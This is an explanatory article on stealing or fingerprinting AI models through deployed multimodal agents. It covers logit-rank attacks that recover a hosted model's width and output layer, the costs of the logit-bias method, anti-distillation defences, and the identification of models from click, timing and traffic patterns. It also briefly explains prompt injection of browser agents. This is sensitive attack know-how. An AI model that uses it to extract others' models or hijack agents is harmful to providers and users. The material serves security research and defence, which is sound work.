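# Model theft and extraction through deployed multimodal agents

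## How a multimodal agent is built and who can observe it

Model extraction means learning a hosted model's properties, parameters or behaviour from its outputs. Companies keep many of their most valuable language models on their own servers and sell access by the request, so an outsider who wants to study or copy one has to work from its answers. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers, and later work with chatbots, where the attacker sends text and gets text back. Multimodal agents widen the problem because they take in screenshots as well as text, act by clicking, typing and calling tools, and affect websites and networks that belong to other people.

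An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts this with a standalone language model, which takes one input, produces one output and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent keeps state between steps and changes things outside itself, so an observer has far more to watch.

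### One request through a browser agent

When a customer asks a browser agent to find a train ticket, the request first goes to the harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, runs its actions and manages its tools. The model has no direct connection to the browser, so the harness takes a screenshot and sends it with the request to the provider's API, the interface through which outside programs use the model. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* gives an example in which the model returns a left click at pixel position (512, 742), followed by a call for a new screenshot. The harness, in this case the customer's application, performs the click, captures the changed screen and sends the image in the next request. The cycle repeats until the model returns plain text instead of an action.

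Harnesses differ in what they pass along. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes one system for both desktop and web. The desktop agent gets screenshots, while the web agent also gets information from the DOM, the browser's structured description of a page. Both versions store the screenshots and the results of actions. Whoever runs the harness can keep an execution trace, which is a record of an agent's actions, tool calls, intermediate results and timings.

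The screenshot passes through three components on the provider's servers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write them as functions in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*: V = E(x), then Z = P(V), then f([Z; emb(q)]). The vision encoder E turns each small patch of the screenshot x into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector P, a small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model f uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the written request q and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

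In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, so the visual parts make up roughly 0.06 per cent of the total. They took the encoder from the Kimi model family and the language model from the GLM family, and trained only the projector between them. An attacker therefore cannot identify an agent's language model from its encoder alone.

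Developers also reuse published encoders. Alibaba's Qwen team started from the released weights of SigLIP-2 and trained them further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *LLaDA-UI* (2026), a model for operating graphical interfaces, also started from a SigLIP encoder. Qwen3-VL then merges every two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as height × width ÷ (16 × 16 × 4). A browser window of 1,024 by 768 pixels therefore becomes 768 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a toolbar icon.

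The patch vectors, the weights and the logits (the scores the model gives every possible next token before they become probabilities) stay on the provider's servers, and the customer normally receives only text and actions. The customer's setup varies more. OpenAI lets developers connect the model to their own browser, one hosted by a partner company, or one hosted by OpenAI. With either of the first two, a developer who uses OpenAI's toolkit keeps control of the session and its permissions, but the page text or screenshots still go to OpenAI.

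### What an attacker may want

The easiest thing for an attacker to extract is the identity of the model that drives the agent, meaning its name and version. Fingerprinting identifies a model or component from regularities in its behaviour. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who knows the name can choose attacks that already work on that model instead of probing blindly. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of motive reconnaissance and distinguishes it from theft, where the attacker wants the model itself because it was so expensive to make.

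A model's components and parameters are harder to extract. These include which encoder it uses, how wide a layer is, and the numbers in a layer. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of copying models that grade other models' answers, treats extracting them as a separate category from copying what a model does. Researchers have recovered the output layer through ordinary queries, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

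The harness includes the hidden instructions and tools around the model. Among these are the system prompt, which a developer places before the user's request, and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for a kind of task. The company that wrote them is often a customer of the company that trained the model. In that case, a leak hurts the customer but reveals nothing about the model's weights.

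An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. This is called distillation, whether or not the owner permits it. Companies have reported large-scale campaigns of this kind. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the threat, rates the difficulty as low to moderate where the provider has no access controls or query limits. The difficulty rises for complex outputs such as control policies, and an agent's clicks are more like a control policy than a chat answer.

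No number of queries can determine a model's weights exactly. Jagielski and colleagues show that, in a common type of network, doubling one neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. Countless different sets of weights therefore behave identically, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs can at best narrow the model down to a family of equivalents. Getting the actual weight file requires access to a machine that holds it.

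### Where the weights are

Hijacking an agent is therefore less damaging to the model's owner than it may sound. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Anthropic warns that text on webpages or inside images may override what the user asked for. The attacker can then control whatever the agent's tools can reach, which may include the user's files, logged-in accounts and the system prompt, and can query the model at the customer's expense. But the attack does not change the model's weights, and the provider sends back only the model's answers. The weights produce those answers but are never part of the model's input, so the model cannot output them even if it follows every instruction.

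Stealing hosted weights requires a different kind of break-in. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who already controls the model server and can read the weights unencrypted, and examines how that attacker might smuggle so large a file out through the server's ordinary responses. An instruction injected into a restaurant's booking page does not give an attacker that access unless the agent's own tools can reach into the provider's servers.

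Users can have direct access to the weights of a model that runs on their own device. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that Chrome by default downloads a multi-gigabyte file with the weights of Gemini Nano, one of Google's small models, to desktop computers. The computer's owner therefore doesn't need to extract the model through queries, and a compromised agent with access to local files could in principle copy the file. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier finding that most mobile apps leave their on-device models unprotected, while others encrypt the file but leave the readable parameters in memory.

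Secure hardware gives only partial protection. Phones and laptops can have a protected enclave that even the device's owner cannot look into, but it is too small and slow to run a whole language model. Designers therefore keep light operations inside it and send the heavy multiplications, with disguised weights, to the ordinary graphics chip. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke several published methods of disguising weights with a single attack and trained close copies of the protected models. The attacker had the advantage of a little task data and access to the public base model from which the owner had made the private one. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers' own stronger disguise reduced the quality of the copies to about what an attacker can get from queries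 alone, but they tested it only against the attack it was built to stop.

### Four observers

Paying customers with API access can observe the most. They choose the input, so they can show the model any picture, including artificial test images that no real screen would display, and they receive the full text and every action. Customers with text-only access do not see the model's parameters, internal states, token probabilities or training data (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*). Someone who buys a finished agent instead of API access usually sees even less, because the vendor runs the harness and may show only the browser window and a final report.

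The owner of a website can see what an agent does on the site. Lugoloobi and colleagues placed a small script in the pages that agents visited, which logged where each click landed, how far the agent scrolled, which keys it pressed and when, to the millisecond. The owner cannot see the model's internals, its written reasoning or its traffic with the provider. The recorded actions also reflect the harness, which turns the model's decisions into clicks and adds its own delays.

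Someone who watches encrypted traffic, such as the operator of an office network or a public hotspot, cannot read the messages but can still see packet sizes, directions and timings. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that these can reveal both which model is answering and something about the user's data, the category of the prompt. *Whisper Leak* (2025) also infers conversation topics from traffic. What observers can see depends on where they sit on the route. When a customer runs the harness locally, an observer on the local network can see two streams, one to the provider and one to the website, but the second is no longer visible there if the browser runs in the provider's data centre. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which considers how a company might find unauthorised agents, adds that traffic gives only a probable answer and does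 not show which program or person on a machine was responsible.

The fourth observer plants instructions in a page, an email or an image for the agent to read. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this vulnerability to the agent receiving the user's wishes, harmless page content and hostile text through one stream of observations. By default, this attacker cannot see what the agent does. They learn something only if the agent sends information out, for example by visiting an address they control or posting somewhere they can read. A website owner who logs activity on a page can also take this role by adding instructions to it.

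### How researchers measure success

A surrogate is the attacker's own model, trained or adapted to behave like the target. Capability is how well it solves tasks. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the target's, mistakes included. The two come apart easily. Imagine 100 tasks in which an agent must click the right button among several:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
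| Target right | 65 | 15 |
| Target wrong | 15 | 5 |

Both models solve 80 of the 100 tasks, so the surrogate has matched the target's capability. They click the same button in the 65 tasks that both get right. If they also click the same button in one of the five that both get wrong, fidelity is only 66 per cent. A perfectly faithful copy would have failed the same 20 tasks as the target by clicking the same wrong buttons.

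Real surrogates can also perform equally well on tests while differing in how closely they imitate the target. Liu and colleagues trained two surrogates by different methods on 1,000 queries each, and both averaged about 61 per cent on a set of standard tests. On a measure of how closely their text resembled the target's, one scored 0.337 and the other 0.073, probably because the second method kept only the bare answers and discarded the surrounding wording. The second surrogate may be good enough for a thief who wants a working product, but it is a poor stand-in for someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the original.

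Those 1,000 queries were the query budget, the number of requests an attacker may send. Query budgets for agents need to be counted carefully, because one task can take twenty requests if the harness sends each step separately.

Studies that identify models usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions labeled as model A that really came from A, and recall is the share of A's sessions that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If A produced 80 sessions and the classifier labels 50 as A, 40 of them correctly, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the models, and with 14 models random guessing gives about 0.07.

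### What each kind of evidence can show

Jagielski and colleagues prove that extracting certain small networks takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can have and the network is 3k neurons wide. With 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is 256^10, or about 10^24 queries. However, these networks were designed to be hard to extract, and the proof covers only attackers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. The same paper mentions a team that got around that limit by measuring a processor's power consumption.

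Experiments with known models let researchers check their answers, but the results can transfer poorly to other settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models with F1 scores as high as 0.96 when every agent used the same harness, but a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. The classifier had learned to recognise models only as they behaved in the harness it was trained on.

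Tests of commercial products get closer to what attackers face, but testers have no ground truth to check their results against. *FP-Agent* (2026) tried to distinguish seven browsing agents, some of them proprietary, by their browsers and behaviour. Telling them apart would show that the products differ, but only the vendor can check whether the difference comes from the model, the harness or the browser. Likewise, a tester who extracts what looks like a system prompt has no original to compare it with.

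Accusations by companies and governments are the hardest to weigh because the accuser may hold logs that no outsider can inspect and may have a commercial or political reason to publish. Zhao and colleagues note that developers have contested some of these claims. Logs can show that certain accounts sent many queries, but not what the people behind those accounts trained afterwards. A rival model that sounds like the original may have picked up its phrases from machine-written pages on the public web.

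## What mathematics says a model's outputs disclose

In early 2024, two research teams independently showed that ordinary OpenAI customers could measure the width of its hosted models, and even copy one of their layers, from numbers that the API returned alongside the text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same linear algebra. Providers have since changed the interfaces that allowed these attacks, but the algebra still holds and explains why what an attacker can learn depends so heavily on what an interface returns.

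### Why logits give away the width

Just before a language model chooses a token, it represents the input as a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The model multiplies h by a matrix W, the output layer, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the vector of logits, ℓ = Wh. A new prompt changes h but not W.

Because the vocabulary is much larger than the width, the logits cannot vary freely. Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a width of 1 and W = (2, −1, 3). A hidden value of 1 gives the logits (2, −1, 3), and a hidden value of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). The logits are always a multiple of (2, −1, 3), so they lie on a line in three-dimensional space. In a model of width d, the logits lie in a d-dimensional subspace.

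An attacker who collects logit vectors from many prompts can arrange them as the columns of a matrix L. Then L = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so L has rank at most d however many prompts the attacker sends. The rank reaches d if W has full rank and d of the hidden vectors are independent, which is almost always the case after slightly more than d prompts.

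Suppose the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The attacker sends 5,000 prompts and collects 5,000 vectors of 100,000 logits each. The matrix of these vectors, L, has rank 4,096, whereas 5,000 unrelated vectors of that length would almost certainly give a rank of 5,000. The attacker finds the rank by computing the singular values of L, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The first 4,096 are large, and the other 904 are tiny and differ from zero only because of rounding errors, so the attacker looks for the sudden drop. With only 3,000 prompts there would be no drop, and the attacker would learn only that the width is at least 3,000. Logits for 5,000 of the tokens are enough, which cuts the data from 500 million numbers to 25 million.

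Carlini and colleagues tried this on six models with published widths, and their estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the remaining directions were too weak to detect at the model's normal numerical precision.

### From the width to the layer itself

The same calculation gives the attacker a scrambled copy of the output layer. Singular value decomposition factors L into UΣRᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. If the attacker keeps only the d large ones, then UΣ = WG, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. In the toy model, G is a single number. The outputs (2, −1, 3) and (4, −2, 6) could come from W = (2, −1, 3) with hidden values 1 and 2, or from W = (1, −0.5, 1.5) with hidden values 2 and 4.

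In the larger example, W has 409.6 million entries and G has 16.8 million, so the attacker has determined all but about 4 per cent of the layer's degrees of freedom. To check their copies, Carlini and colleagues used the open models' true weights to compute the best-fitting G. The remaining error was 100 to 500 times smaller than for a random matrix.

More queries cannot completely remove the ambiguity. For any invertible matrix S, Wh = (WS)(S⁻¹h), so a model with the output layer WS gives identical logits if its earlier layers produce S⁻¹h instead of h. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of standard transformers can be adjusted to do this whenever S is a rotation or reflection, which leaves about d²/2 numbers permanently unknown. They also describe a way to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but the computation can grow with the sixth power of the width, and they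 tried it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

### What the attacks recovered

No commercial API returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to any token's logit, a feature meant for steering or blocking words. Together, these features made it possible to recover every token's logit relative to that of a reference token R. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five alongside R. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B, where z is a logit before the bias is added and y is a reported log-probability. Each request reveals four new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

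Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish two of them. The team extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage, and estimated the cost of doing so for the others.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
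| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. But they estimated the width at about 4,096, arguing that widths are usually powers of two and that corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank. The second argument is sound, but the first is weak, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. Their guess of about 7 billion active parameters is weaker still, because it relies on the usual relation between width and size. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could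 be far larger in total.

They also showed that the subspace works as a signature. One output from a checkpoint (a saved training stage) of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. A customer could use this to detect when a provider has swapped or retrained a model without saying so. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. These findings all concern the model itself, except for the hidden prompt, which is part of the software around it.

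### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped letting the bias affect the log-probabilities it reported, which blocked the faster version of the attack. A slower version needs no log-probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until that token becomes the model's answer, and the bias required reveals how far its logit was behind the top token's. The best such method took about 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request before. Removing the bias feature blocks this version too, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. A provider can also make a model's width appear larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small by adding small random components to its last step, which made it appear 1,024 wide.

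Access to token probabilities has since become patchy. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In 2026 developers reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that their requests for them had started to fail. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and was told that Google intended it and that 3.X models no longer return the probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using OpenAI's toolkit with Claude models, lists requests for log-probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored".

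Developers' posts on OpenAI's forum suggest that the company still exposes some probabilities. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have not returned them since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got them from both models by switching reasoning off, but received an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that, with reasoning off, gpt-5.4 returned up to 20 alternatives per token, but the same request to gpt-5.4-mini failed. These are users' tests and cover nothing later than GPT-5.4. Even where probabilities are available, 20 that the customer cannot influence disclose far less than 100,000 logits would.

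### What the output layer leaves hidden

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack from the output layer to the layer before it, because the earlier layers are nonlinear and the rank argument needs a purely linear step. They could, however, tell which of two common normalisation methods a model used, because with one of them the logits span one fewer dimension after the attacker subtracts their average. A model's width and output layer do not determine its number of layers, its training data or any of its earlier weights.

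The logits do not identify the vision encoder. Whether the prompt is a picture or a sentence, they are the output matrix W times a hidden vector of width d. Two agents with the same language model but different encoders would therefore produce logits in the same subspace, if their developers had left W unchanged. The rank measures the language model's width, not the encoder's, so identifying the encoder requires another method, such as comparing the model's responses to specially designed test images.

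### How little a click carries

An observer learns far less from an agent's actions than from logits. Suppose the observer sees only clicks on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Each click is at one of a million positions, so it carries at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits. If the weights cannot be compressed and the observer knows nothing about them in advance, recovering them exactly takes at least 1.12 trillion ÷ 20 = 56 billion clicks.

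This counting bound is illustrative, and nobody has a method that comes close to it. Real clicks carry much less than 20 bits because they mostly land on a few buttons. If a click is equally likely to land on any of 32 buttons, it carries 5 bits, and the minimum rises to 224 billion clicks. Even unlimited clicks would not distinguish between sets of weights that produce identical behavior.

For a paying customer who receives text, the minimum falls to about 67 million replies, because a reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16,600 bits. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of counting to judge their slower attack, in which each request returns a single token. At the precision they reached, the minimum was about three requests per logit, close to the 3.7 they needed. But they were recovering logits, and could turn each answer directly into a constraint on the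 logits. There is no similarly direct way to turn a click into a constraint on a weight deep inside a network.

The bound does not limit the copying of behaviour, because a surrogate can act like the target without sharing any of its weights. The surrogate also starts from an already capable model. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on solutions to about 5,200 school mathematics problems, with each solution at most roughly 1,000 tokens long. The student's accuracy rose from under 1 per cent to about 57 per cent. Those solutions contain at most about 100 million bits, while the student's weights take up 48 billion. The same student trained on only questions and final answers reached 3.4 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from the written reasoning.

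### Whether useful answers can be made useless for training

Since so little data is enough, a provider might try to alter its answers so that they still help customers but are useless for training a surrogate. Allouah and colleagues model this as a game in which the provider's model is the teacher and the surrogate is the student. The teacher moves first, replacing its original answer distribution, π_ref, with a released one, π_rel. The student then decides how much weight to give each released answer in training, which produces an effective distribution, π_eff.

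Each side has a limit set in KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The released answers may differ from the originals by at most ε on average, so that they stay useful, and the student's mix may differ from the released answers by at most ρ. A function v(x, y) gives the training value of answer y to prompt x. The student tries to maximise the average of v, and the teacher tries to minimise that maximum.

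Against a fixed teacher, the student's best move is π_eff ∝ π_rel · exp(ηv), which puts more weight on valuable answers. Against a fixed student, the teacher's best move is π_rel ∝ π_ref · exp(−λv), which makes those answers rarer. The budgets determine the strengths η and λ. Suppose two answers are equally likely under π_ref, one with value 1 and the other with value 0. With λ = 1, the teacher gives the valuable answer 27 per cent of the time. A student with η = 1 then multiplies that answer's weight by e, about 2.7, which returns its probability to 50 per cent.

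Combining the two formulas gives π_eff ∝ π_ref · exp((η − λ)v). A student that can set η = λ therefore undoes this defence entirely, provided it can estimate v as well as the teacher can and has collected enough answers. The teacher's strategy should therefore take the student's reply into account. Allouah and colleagues prove that a best strategy of this kind exists when there are finitely many prompts and answers, but they don't prove how much the student can still gain under it. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a teacher can keep its answers useful while preventing a student from training on them successfully.

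It also depends on two simplifications. It treats closeness to the original answers as a measure of usefulness to customers, although a small change can ruin an answer and a large one can leave it just as good. It also assumes that each answer has a fixed value regardless of the others, although in practice the hundredth example of a trick teaches less than the first.

The experiments are more informative about current defences. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One defence, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher away from text that would help a student learn. The other, product of experts, blends the teacher's predictions with those of a small stand-in student. An ordinary student trained on all the released answers equally, while an adaptive student gave more weight to the ones that seemed most helpful. The scores are the percentages of school problems (GSM8K)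 and harder competition problems (MATH) solved.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

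On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, and it also lowers the teacher's score by 5. The adaptive student was a weak attacker that only reweighted answers it already had. A real attacker could send new prompts or rewrite the answers, so the true leakage is probably higher. The MATH results are similar but noisier.

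Another defence, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning after the fact, had reportedly cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent without hurting the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues found that the median explanation in its published training data had shrunk from 240 words to 2. This leaves almost no working for a customer to check, though it doesn't affect customers who want only the final number. Allouah and colleagues tested only mathematics. An agent's provider could shorten explanations in the same way, but it would still have to send the clicks, and a customer could save each screenshot with the click that followed as a training example.

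## Experiments that identify the model from clicks, timing and network traffic

An agent's clicks carry far too little information to reconstruct a model's billions of weights, but picking one model out of 14 takes only about 3.8 bits (log₂ 14). Website owners and network observers can often get that much without querying the model. It is harder to tell whether they have identified the model, the harness around it or the servers it runs on.

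### Asking the model questions

Early work relied on questions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends eight questions to an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, and identifies the underlying language model from the answers. It adapts a technique from network security, in which a scanner sends unusual packets to a remote computer and identifies its operating system from the replies.

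Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4. Such mistakes usually arise because developers train one model on the outputs of another. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt.

A useful question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever system prompt and settings the developer has chosen. Harmful requests work well because each model's refusals have a distinctive wording that rarely changes. Ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages also help. Pasquini and colleagues searched about 50 candidate questions for the eight that worked best together. A small neural network then compares the eight answers with those of known models.

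The tool identified 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers simulated all the applications by combining 60 system prompts with varied sampling settings and common ways of wrapping a user's request. The method did much worse when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it for the harder task of tracing 22 suspect models to the models they came from, as an owner might do to prove copying. Its top match was correct for 5 models, and the correct answer was among its top three for 11.

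### Watching an agent browse

Questions leave a record that the application's owner may notice. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a website could identify an agent's model only by observing its behavior. They had 14 multimodal models browse live sites. Nine were open models run on the researchers' own machine, and five were accessed through APIs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In two sets of tasks, the models answered questions using Wikipedia, and in two others they shopped on Amazon. Each model attempted all 1,050 tasks once. The harness, Midscene.js, gave every model the same browser window, only screenshots as input, and up to five minutes per task.

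The researchers added their logging script through the browser, without involving Wikipedia or Amazon, but a site owner could put the same script in its pages. They computed 41 numbers from each session's log. Many describe timing, such as the wait before the first action, the average gap between events, and whether the agent slows down in the second half of the session. Others describe how far the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks spread across the screen, how often it goes back a page, and what share of its key presses are keys like Enter and Tab instead of letters.

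The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on half the tasks, tuned them on a quarter and tested them on the remaining quarter. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, performed best overall. Its F1 score for Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, was 96.1 per cent on one of the Wikipedia sets. The weakest result was 45.4 per cent for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a shopping set, and random guessing would give about 7 per cent.

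The 96 per cent in the paper's abstract is therefore the score for one model on one set of tasks. The detailed results include a higher score, 97.4 per cent, for Qwen3.5-27B on the other Wikipedia set. Macro-F1, which ranged from 72.6 to 79.4 per cent, is a better guide to what a site owner could expect across all 14 models.

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and identifiability was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero, so the classifier was not simply sorting models by ability. On one set of Wikipedia questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 per cent correctly, and the classifier identified it with an F1 score of 69 per cent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating interfaces, answered under 3 per cent correctly, but the classifier identified it with an F1 score of 90 per cent.

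Identification improves as more events are logged. Averaged over the four task sets, macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. If an agent opens one page, reads it and leaves, a site that wants to tailor an attack has little evidence of which model the agent is running.

### Models the classifier has never seen

New models appear often, so a site will get visits from models its classifier was not trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues simulated this by retraining the classifier 14 times, leaving out a different model each time, and checking whether the missing model's sessions stood out as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random session from the missing model looks less familiar than a random session from a known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

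Most models scored above 0.60, which is better than chance but would produce many false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84 on one Wikipedia set. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets. The classifier rated its sessions as more familiar than those of models it was trained on. A site owner could therefore misidentify a new model without any warning.

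### A change of task, site or harness

In the same experiments, the results depended on having matching training data. Random guessing among the six models would be correct about 17 per cent of the time.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Models | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task set | The same task set | 14 | 73–79 |
| One task set | The other task set on that site | 14 | 41–56 |
| Both task sets on a site | Either task set on that site | 14 | 71–81 |
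| Both task sets on a site | The other site | 14 | 26–30 |
| One harness | The same harness | 6 | 80–83 |
| One harness | The other harness | 6 | 10–21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 6 | 74–81 |

The poor transfer between sites is less of a problem for site owners, who need to recognise agents only on their own pages. They can run known agents through a variety of tasks there and train a classifier on the results.

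Differences between harnesses are a bigger problem, because the visitor chooses the harness. The second harness in these tests was Browser Use, a popular open-source tool that shows the model a page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained on one harness and tested on the other performed near chance, whichever harness was used for training.

This can happen even when both models behave consistently. Suppose model A pauses for four seconds between actions in one harness and model B for six. If another harness adds three seconds to every pause, model A pauses for seven seconds there and looks like model B. A classifier trained on examples from both harnesses can first tell the harnesses apart, perhaps by their typing speed, and then compare pauses within each. This would explain why pooling the data restored macro-F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. The recovery shows that the model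 leaves a trace in both harnesses, but the classifier could fail again on a third harness that was not in the training data.

The classifier might also be picking up differences between servers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models on two different serving programs, trained the classifier on one and tested it on the other. Macro-F1 was 0.83 to 0.84, so the classifier was not just recognising the serving program. Without timing information, it still reached 0.70 to 0.73 in the same test. However, they did not vary the graphics chips or the location of the servers. In the main experiment, nine models ran on the researchers' hardware and five in other companies' data centres, so some of the timing differences may come from the machines rather than the models.

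### Random delays and standard instructions

Timing was the strongest signal in the main experiment, so the obvious defence is to disrupt it. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell sharply as the delays grew, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy.

Random delays average out over many actions. A random delay between zero and five seconds adds an average of 2.5 seconds to every pause, whichever model is running. The standard deviation is about 1.4 seconds for a single delay, but only about 0.3 seconds for the average of 25 delays. If one model normally pauses a full second longer than another, the difference is still visible after 25 actions, by which point the delays have added about a minute to the user's task. Delays also don't hide where the agent clicks or which keys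 it uses, and the retrained classifier relied more on those.

Their other defence was to give every model the same browsing instructions, such as to start with one short search, inspect the results in order and avoid revisiting pages. They tested this on shopping tasks with four models in Browser Use, where chance is 25 per cent. The classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but rose to 0.955 after retraining on sessions with the new instructions. A classifier trained on sessions with and without the instructions scored about 0.9 on either kind.

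Both defences made the training data out of date but did not remove the differences between the models. An attacker can collect new data by running the same models with the same delays or instructions. This is harder if the vendor keeps its settings private and changes them often. The attacker may also be unable to find out which model a closed product uses, and would then have no reliable label to train on. A more thorough defence would have the harness standardise the timing, click positions and order of actions, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test one.

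### Recognising a product without knowing its model

Other researchers have reported perfect or nearly perfect scores on a different task. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agent systems with 100 per cent accuracy. Each system visited seven pages of a specially built website 30 times. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, the encryption handshake, the browser headers sent with each request, and the agent's behaviour on the page. Behaviour alone gave 100 per cent accuracy, while each of the other signals alone gave between 77 and 86 per cent.

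Three of the six systems, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so any differences between them must have come from the harness or the machine it ran on. AutoGen and Skyvern put text into a form without pressing any keys, and 89 per cent of Browser Use's requests contained combinations of headers that a real browser would not send. Kang and colleagues kept the model fixed because they wanted to identify agents rather than models.

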